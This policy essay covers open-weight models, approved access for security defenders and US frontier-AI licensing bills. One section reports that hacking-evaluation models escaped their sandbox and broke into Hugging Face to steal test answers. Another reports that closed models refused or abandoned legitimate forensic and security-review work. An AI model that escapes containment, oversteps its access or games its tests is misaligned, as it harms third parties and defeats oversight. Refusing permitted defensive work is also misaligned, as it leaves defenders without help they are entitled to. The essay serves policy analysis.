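All these figures rely on advertised prices, which can overstate the benefit. A bank may pay more for a closed model because it trusts the supplier, would find switching expensive or does not want to use a Chinese model. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons from habit. If the bank's reasons are good, switching would save it money but might leave it worse off. The saving per task can also differ from the saving per token. On AISI's long simulated attack, the saving over closed Claude models was about 46% with GLM-5.2 and 99% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.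 Companies that run a model themselves must also pay for staff and security.

Advertised prices can also understate the benefit. OpenRouter's data exclude models that people run on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue left out fine-tuned versions and subscription chatbots. They also did not count what other developers learn from a published model, which they think could be worth more than the savings they measured. Competition from cheap open models presumably holds down the price of closed ones too, which benefits people who never use an open model. The large price gap is well established, but the $24.8 billion is a rough estimate of what customers could gain from it. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights.

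A closed developer could offer much of the same saving by cutting its prices or letting rival companies host its model. It has little commercial reason to do either unless competitors force it to.

### Privacy, adaptation and research

Customers of a closed model also depend on its developer to protect their privacy. The developer can promise not to keep their data, which may be enough for most businesses. That promise is harder to make when the work is dangerous, because developers monitor for misuse by keeping records of what customers do. Anthropic requires approved security professionals in its *Cyber Verification Program* to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption. It plans to let eligible organisations store that data in cloud systems they control, which would recover part of the privacy benefit of open weights. Hosted models also cannot serve clinics or ships that lack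 a reliable internet connection, which is one of the uses Tse and colleagues list for open weights.

Hosted access does better on adaptation. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is often enough for a company that wants a model to write in its house style or sort insurance claims. But the customer can use only the methods and models the developer offers, and cannot take the adapted model elsewhere. These limits matter most to users whom developers have little commercial reason to serve, such as speakers of languages with few written texts.

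Researchers lose more. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models function inside needs direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. Other scientists need a fixed copy of a model to repeat an experiment, and a hosted model may change or disappear. Many of these studies can use an open model that is a few months old, so they are only delayed. But when a behaviour appears only in the newest models, researchers who wait for an open model to catch up lose the chance to warn people in time.

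Developers sometimes let outsiders examine a closed model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate what had gone wrong, and they published their own report. Such arrangements can give researchers records of the model's reasoning and training that a download would not include. But OpenAI chose the investigators. It also shut down and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, which was sensible for security but means that other scientists cannot run their own tests on it.

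### Competition and the risk of losing access

Nvidia's open letter makes an economic case for open models as well as a security one. New companies, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without paying to train their own. They can use a small specialised model for routine work and pay for the most capable one only when a task needs it. Open weights also create competition among businesses that host models, make chips for them and build products on them. Customers are harder to lock in when they can move a model from one host to another and keep anything they have added to it.

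Much of this competition could survive with closed models. Companies can build products on an API, and developers of closed models compete with each other. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter customers spent $2.7 million with Anthropic, $831,000 with Google, and about $350,000 each with OpenAI and xAI in one week of September 2025. But closed models do not allow competition between hosts. A company that builds on an API also depends on a supplier that may launch a rival product.

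Openness may also weaken the incentive to invest. A developer may hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that its competitors can use for free. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes earlier theoretical work by Xu and colleagues, in which knowledge that spreads to rivals can reduce investment and leave society worse off. That work shows only a theoretical possibility, and Chinese companies have kept publishing very large models. Still, lower investment in future models may partly offset the savings on current ones.

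A downloaded copy also protects users against losing access. A supplier can raise its prices, retire a model or close an account. A government can order the supplier to stop serving customers, as happened in mid-2026, when users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that this restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

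A customer that relies only on hosted models has none to use while access is interrupted. Using two or three suppliers protects the customer against trouble at one company, but not against an order that covers all of them. An open model kept in reserve protects against both. It can be less capable than the model it replaces, as long as it can handle essential work. The protection covers only the version the customer has already downloaded, because the developer can stop publishing new ones.

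### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tested several of these arguments. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI used versions that refused fewer hacking requests, and it switched off the filters it applies to public models. The models could install software packages but were supposed to have no other access to the internet.

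The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

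Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-based monitoring spotted the intrusion. Staff then had to find out what the intruder had reached and which passwords and keys it had taken. They first sent the record of its actions, which ran to more than 17,000 entries, to leading closed models through an API. The record was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

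The team switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data, including the credentials in it, left the company.

At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew who had attacked them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

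The open model mainly saved time. It did not detect the attack, and people could have read the record without it, though more slowly. Saving several days is valuable because an intruder can use a stolen password until somebody cancels it. Closed models were available to Hugging Face, but it depended on their suppliers, whose filters blocked this work.

Other users had similar trouble. The computer scientist Andrew Ng asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's own software for security flaws. One model stopped partway through, and the session with the other tried to switch to a weaker model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (Ng, 2026, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*). Willison could not get Fable 5 to proofread an article about the attack.

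People drew different conclusions. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the filters had harmed defence and that limits on American models only made the country less competitive. Forlini (2026) quotes both in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Sherman (2026) argued in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. Hugging Face could still have tried an American open model such as gpt-oss, though gpt-oss was nearly a year old.

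Hugging Face's own disclosure was more cautious. It advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

That caution is right, because GLM-5.2 had few working safeguards and would process attack code for anyone, which made it both useful and dangerous. Hugging Face also had advantages that most victims lack. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, as Forkast noted, so at one byte each the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes of memory. A company with expert staff and its own AI servers can run a model that size during an emergency, but a dental practice cannot. A smaller organisation could rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, but it would have to send its data outside.

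The incident is also weak evidence for publishing the most capable models. Open models were some months behind closed ones at hacking, but GLM-5.2 was still good enough for this work. This result supports having some capable open model available for defence, which requires much less than publishing every frontier model as soon as it is ready.

### Approved access for defenders

The strongest reply to Hugging Face's experience is that defenders need permission to use hosted models for security work, which developers can give without publishing the models. Such programmes existed before the attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes one that had started five months earlier. In mid-July Anthropic offered security professionals a free programme that covered Opus and Sonnet, but not Fable.

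OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then urged other organisations to get approval and practise analysing logs with AI before they needed to. In *The Defender's Window*, he recommended a version called Daybreak Blue for investigating attacks and studying malicious software.

In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests it answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% and Daybreak Blue 2%. Joining a programme can therefore make very little difference if a member has the wrong level of access. Most of the requests were closer to attacking than to investigating an attack, so the tests do not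 show how Daybreak Blue would have handled Hugging Face's logs.

OpenAI also tried to reach organisations without in-house experts. It let security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into the services they sell, though OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the customers do not get direct access to the models. In September the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for organisations with small budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. By then 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

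To prevent another escape, OpenAI paused one stage of training for models it planned to release and tightened its monitoring. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

Anthropic's programme had also grown by October. Its basic level now covers the kind of investigation that Hugging Face carried out, and individuals can apply as well as companies. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, but that is half the length of a four-day attack, so a defender has to apply beforehand. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

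An organisation that signs up early for approved access could probably get most of what GLM-5.2 gave Hugging Face. It would also get a stronger model and a supplier able to notice if someone stole the account. But approved access would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house, and it would not help a defender whose supplier or government had cut off access. Organisations that never thought to apply would benefit only if their security company had applied for them. A defender with enough staff and money can avoid most of these gaps by arranging approved access and keeping an open model in reserve.

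### Who controls the most capable models

Approved access leaves the developer in charge of who gets approval. Many supporters of open weights object to this more than to the price or the inconvenience. They think AI is too powerful to centralise. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable models will give great economic, political or military power to whoever controls them.
2. If the weights stay closed, a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, decide who may use the models and for what.
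3. Those companies and governments will sometimes make mistakes or favour themselves, and outsiders will find it hard to notice or correct this.
4. Publishing the weights moves enough of that power to other people to justify the risk.

Cybersecurity has already reached the second step. In 2026 organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for early access to Mythos, and Axios observed that it was now up to AI companies to decide who gets the industry's most advanced tools. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the company's highest level of access. There are good reasons for such checks, but a company that fails one may have no comparable supplier.

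The attack on Hugging Face supports the third step. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team inside OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the warning did not reach the people who later led the response. Outsiders could not have raised the alarm, because they did not know the main model existed. Nvidia argues in its letter that relying on a small number of closed models creates a related risk, because one failure can affect everyone who depends on them.

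The fourth step is the weakest. Amodei replies that open weights still need large amounts of compute to run, so publishing them spreads power less widely than it seems to. A university with one suitable server can run a few copies of Kimi K3, while a company or government with a huge data centre can run a great many at once and put them to work on research, surveillance or hacking. The owner of the data centre therefore has far more power, even though both have the same weights. Publication also hands the model to authoritarian governments that already have the computers to use it.

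The reply does not fully answer the argument, because control of a model involves both the power to use it on a large scale, which depends mainly on compute, and the power to deny it to others. Open weights have little effect on the first but greatly reduce the second, since a customer refused by one host can go to another or rent a machine. For a newspaper or an opposition party, modest use that nobody can forbid may be worth more than heavier use that depends on a company's approval.

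Even that protection depends on a small group of developers, who can stop publishing at any time and already release some models only to selected partners at first. The signatories of Nvidia's letter seem to recognise that weights are not enough, since they also ask the government to expand access to compute for new companies and researchers.

Governments could limit developers' power to refuse customers without requiring them to publish weights. They could require developers to serve similar customers on similar terms, explain refusals and allow appeals to an independent body. That would help a security company that Anthropic or OpenAI had rejected unfairly. It would do less for people whose own government wanted to cut them off, and they would have the most reason to want their own copy of the weights.

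## What a licence for frontier AI would require

Developers mostly decide for themselves who may use their strongest models. A licensing law would require a public official to agree first. Politicians, executives and researchers have proposed licences for AI since 2023, but they have used the word for quite different schemes. Some recent American bills include only some parts of a licensing scheme.

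### How a licence differs from other controls

Officials can refuse a licence, withdraw it, or attach conditions to it. Anyone who acts without one commits an offence even if no harm follows.

A simple way to tell a licence from other controls is to ask what happens if the government does nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait. Under the following controls it can carry on:

- Registration and reporting give officials information, but no decision to make. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would have certain developers send reports to the Secretary of Commerce.
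- Mandatory testing adds evidence. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes a compulsory test by CAISI, the government's testing body, before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).
- An audit checks whether a company follows its safety rules. A company with weak rules may pass.
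- An emergency stop order halts something already under way. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
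- Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards. Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, together with a power to block.

Compulsory testing with a power to block release comes close to a licence, but it leaves the government with more to do. Suppose the tests of a new model give a worrying but unclear result in biology. Under a licence, the model stays unreleased while officials investigate further. If officials only have a power to block, they must gather enough evidence to justify an order and perhaps defend it in court, and the developer may release the model in the meantime. A hosted model can still be withdrawn if the order comes late, but published weights can't be recalled.

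### Developer, training run, model, release or user

"License AI" can refer to at least five schemes, each with its own gaps.

| Licence for | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Companies with poor security or careless procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| The training run | Large projects, before the model exists | Small runs, and abilities that appear later |
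| The model | Dangerous abilities that tests can find | Risks that depend on who gets access and how |
| The release | The step from private to public, including publication of weights | Theft, and use inside the company |
| The user | Customers with bad records or no good reason for access | Anyone with a private copy, and the developer itself |

The earlier in development a government requires a licence, the less it knows about the model. Officials who license a training run can judge the security of the data centre, the developer's record and the planned amount of computing, but they have no model to test and have to guess what it will be able to do. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, defined a covered developer to include a person who has only taken steps to start a training run. Officials who license a release can test the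 finished model, but by then the weights exist and somebody could steal them.

Anthropic and OpenAI already run approved-access programmes for security professionals, which are a private equivalent of licences for users. A government version could give applicants clearer rights, but it would depend on the developer to refuse access to everyone else. Slogans such as "a DMV for AI" tend to confuse licensing users with approving the product.

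A country could combine several of these, for example by licensing the few companies that train frontier models and then approving each release. The licence in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was for the private organisations that would check developers' safety work, rather than for any of the five.

### The parts of a scheme

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a useful example because it put numbers and definitions on many choices that licensing proposals leave vague. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July version is no guide to its current text.

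**Threshold.** The July text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Heavier duties fell on "large" developers, which over the previous three years had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That made sense for relieving companies whose models had become ordinary, but it would have prevented the official from extending the law to dangerous models from smaller training runs.

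**Standard of safety.** A regulator must know what it is deciding. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers had to reduce such risks until the model's expected benefits outweighed them. In its simplest form the rule is:

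acceptable if B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. Take a model that would bring $12 billion of benefits a year and might help cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities.

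A regulator could instead set a limit on capability, such as a maximum score on a test of how much a model helps with dangerous virology. This is easier to apply but ignores benefits. Either standard also needs a baseline for comparison. The July definition excluded information already public in similar form, but only if it came from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not have justified its model's dangerous answers merely by showing that another company's model gave similar ones. This would have helped prevent a long series of releases in which developers justified each model by the one before it.

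For evidence about a model, regulators can rely on the developer's tests, hire outsiders to test it or test it themselves. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. If the developer plans to publish the weights, someone should test a version with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version of the Act would have had an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the minimum requirements for safety plans, license the private checkers, review the thresholds and decide which changes to a model needed a new assessment. That is a lot of work for a new office. If a minister makes these decisions, he or she may favour a friendly company. An independent commission is better protected from such pressure, but it is less answerable to voters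 and harder for them to remove.

A testing deadline protects developers from long delays. If an agency can test two models a month and companies submit three, twelve models are waiting after a year, and the newest faces a delay of six months. But the law must also specify what happens when the agency misses the deadline. If the developer may release the model anyway, as in OpenAI's blueprint, a third of the models in this example eventually reach the public without a finished test. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If the model must stay private until testing is finished, a government can suppress it by underfunding the agency.

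A developer that is refused approval needs reasons and a quick appeal hearing before someone other than the original decision-maker. Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish, so some hearings would have to be closed. People who think an approval was a mistake also need a way to appeal. For open weights, that appeal has to come before publication, because winning afterwards would have little effect.

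**Conditions, withdrawal and penalties.** Officials could approve a model only for hosted use, or only for selected customers at first. They could require monitoring and incident reports, and withdraw the licence if the company stopped complying. Fines must be large enough to deter violations. The July bill allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A company at the bottom of the "very large" class earns about $4.6 million a day, so it might well pay the fine to launch a month before its rivals. Breaking an emergency order carried a penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Executives would probably worry more about prosecution than about fines.

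### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a developer that wants to publish its weights. Most of the conditions above assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Once the weights are public, a regulator can punish the company by withdrawing its licence but cannot recover the model. Approval of a hosted service should therefore not cover publication of the weights. The July version of FRONTIER listed the release of weights among the "substantial modifications" that could call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

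A sensible licence for open weights would set strict conditions before release and almost none afterwards. It could require testing the model without safeguards, a period of limited access for defenders, and the removal of dangerous biology from the training data. Regulators would also have to decide whether people who fine-tune a published model need their own licences. Requiring one from every hobbyist would be unworkable, but exempting everyone who fine-tunes would let a company publish a weaker model and leave others to restore the capabilities it had removed.

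The second is a model that never leaves the company. A licence for release would not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The July version of FRONTIER covered such models through reports and safety plans, and defined deployment as making a model available to a third party. A law could instead require approval before internal use, but it would need to define when internal use begins, since developers run unfinished versions throughout training. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so a rule requiring tests before employees used the model could itself have led to the attack. A regulator would have to set rules for how developers contain models during training and testing.

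The third case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company trains its large model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and uses the outputs to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁵. Training the small model took only a fifth of the computing set by the July threshold, but the model may have gained much of the large one's hacking ability. If the law also counted the large model's computing, it would cover the small one, but it might also cover thousands of harmless models trained partly on text written by chatbots.

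A capability threshold would be better in principle, but applying it would require testing small models whose developers may not know they are near the threshold. One compromise is to give every developer a cheap screening test and require a full application only from those whose models score above a set level. A licence for the large model could also require its owner to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk. These measures would do little about a distilled model published anonymously.

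### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that the government should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology.

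That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the proposal more carefully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have access, and that models spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what was happening, and some means of making companies comply, possibly a licence. They acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation or favour large companies.

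In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing system run by an independent body. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 relied on a federal testing programme instead. According to the excerpt on congress.wiki, the bill would have given officials 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the options they were to study for superintelligence included nationalisation.

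Most policy has moved away from licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for a similar policy, under which companies would disclose how they tested powerful models and planned to reduce the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

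A draft bill by Trahan and Obernolte in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Executive Order 14409, signed that month, ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The July version of the FRONTIER bill kept the draft's transparency rules, audits and emergency power, but narrowed its override of state law. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart". Demands grew stronger after the summer's incidents. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that researchers were losing control of AI agents and that the law should require independent monitors inside every leading AI company.

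### The three bills on 4 December 2026

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
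|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block | Evaluations and power to block, without binding federal standards |

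MONITOR, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the only full licensing scheme. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private organisations would do the testing, so the value of an approval would depend on their skill and independence.

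In that account, SAFE does not generally require approval, but it goes further in other ways. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which addresses the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. When the sponsors published an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Maloy is a Republican, which made SAFE the only bipartisan bill of the three.

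SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. If recent trends continue, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download a year before that.

FRONTIER gives companies the most freedom. A verifier can judge whether a developer's precautions are good, but without binding standards the developer has more room to argue about what "good" means. That flexibility has some value while tests change every few months, but it also makes a refusal harder to defend, because officials cannot point to a fixed standard that the model failed to meet.

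The bills' effect on open weights depends on how they define release and deployment, which Hashim and colleagues do not discuss. MONITOR's approval rule would be the strongest of the three on open weights if publishing them counts as a separate release. If one approval covers both a hosted service and a download, a developer could pass the easier test for hosting and then publish the weights. SAFE's early testing would give officials time to object before publication, but its emergency orders could do little afterwards. Its liability rule could also discourage American companies from publishing weights at all, if courts held them responsible for harm caused by copies that others had altered. In July, FRONTIER expressly covered publication, and it would be a serious loss if the final law did not.

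The European Union's AI Act instead requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, ask for a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the terms used here, this is registration with safety duties and a power to intervene. Developers do not need permission to release a model, which spares them a wait for approval, but the Commission may have to act after the weights are public.

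### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued for the Brookings Institution in 2023 that AI licences would strengthen the dominant companies. Compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and security, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $5 billion and 40% for one with $50 million. Investors may decide not to fund the smaller company.

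In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exemptions for small firms. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

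An exemption answers much of Wheeler's objection, but it leaves a safety gap. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company can build a dangerous one before it has many customers. The July version of FRONTIER counted a developer as "large" only if it had both high revenue and high spending, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would not have qualified. The June draft went further and exempted every developer with revenue below $50 million. State laws apply a revenue test only to their heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A better rule would cover any developer whose model is capable enough and have the government pay for small companies' tests.

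In June 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing, with a government power to block releases. That would restrict Anthropic's products as well as its rivals', although it would also suit a company with a large safety staff. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and arguably worse than existing law for stopping a dangerous release. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won.

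Sacks accuses Anthropic of serving itself by asking for too much regulation, and Hashim accuses it of doing so by asking for too little. Both could be right, since a large company can gain from rules that burden newcomers and also from a weak federal law that prevents a stronger one later. OpenAI's position has also changed, from Altman's call for an agency that could withdraw licences to a blueprint in which the tester cannot block anything. The companies' motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a bill is good. Better guides are who pays the testers, whether officials can leave for jobs at the companies they regulate, and whether existing models get an automatic pass that newcomers do not. The July version of FRONTIER required private verifiers to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and officials could revoke a verifier's licence if that changed. SAFE's government evaluators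 would not depend on developers for their income, but the government would have to recruit them from a small group of experts whom the same companies want to hire.

### Feasibility and the quality of tests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more fundamental objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that licensing can stop dangerous models from spreading only if unlicensed developers cannot build them, and that preventing this would require increasingly intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. They also argued that concentrating AI in a few companies would create new dangers, because many users would depend on the same model and its faults. They preferred to strengthen defences against harms such as cyberattacks, whichever model an attacker uses.

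Critics are right that a licence cannot keep a dangerous capability secret for ever, but its supporters can argue for the more modest aim of delay. The first company to reach such a capability usually spends billions of dollars on chips and staff, so officials can find it easily. If a licence delays that company's release by six months, defenders have six months to prepare, even if cheap copies come later. This works only if no other developer, at home or abroad, reaches the same capability sooner, and if defenders use the time. A government that relied on licences and neglected hospitals' computer security would gain very little from the delay.

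David Krueger points out that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Requiring proof of safety might therefore block every frontier model, but if regulators needed proof of danger to refuse a licence, they would let through many models that nobody understands.

The trade-off remains even if tests improve. A regulator might receive 200 applications over several years, 10 of them for dangerous models. If its test caught 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flagged 10% of the 190 harmless models, the regulator would refuse 27 models, 19 of them harmless, and approve 2 dangerous ones. It could give the 27 a second, independent test of the same accuracy and refuse only those that failed both. That would cut the harmless refusals to about 2 but raise the number of dangerous approvals to between 3 and 4.

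A regulator with imperfect tests can still make useful decisions about hosted models because it can approve access in stages. It can let a few hundred vetted customers use a model, study what happens and then allow more. A mistake at that stage may be serious, but officials can limit further damage by withdrawing access. Releasing a model's weights is permanent, so a regulator could reasonably demand much more evidence before approving it, starting with results from a period of hosted use.

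## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before a release. No such law existed in the summer of 2026, but the Trump administration still used an export-control letter and a private request to hold back models from two American companies. Shortly before, it had promised in an executive order not to make licensing compulsory.

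### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

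Under the order, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, so officials can still require a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

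The order has gaps even as a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The test for which models are covered also considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone start an epidemic but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

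### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to selected defenders with fewer. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

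Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

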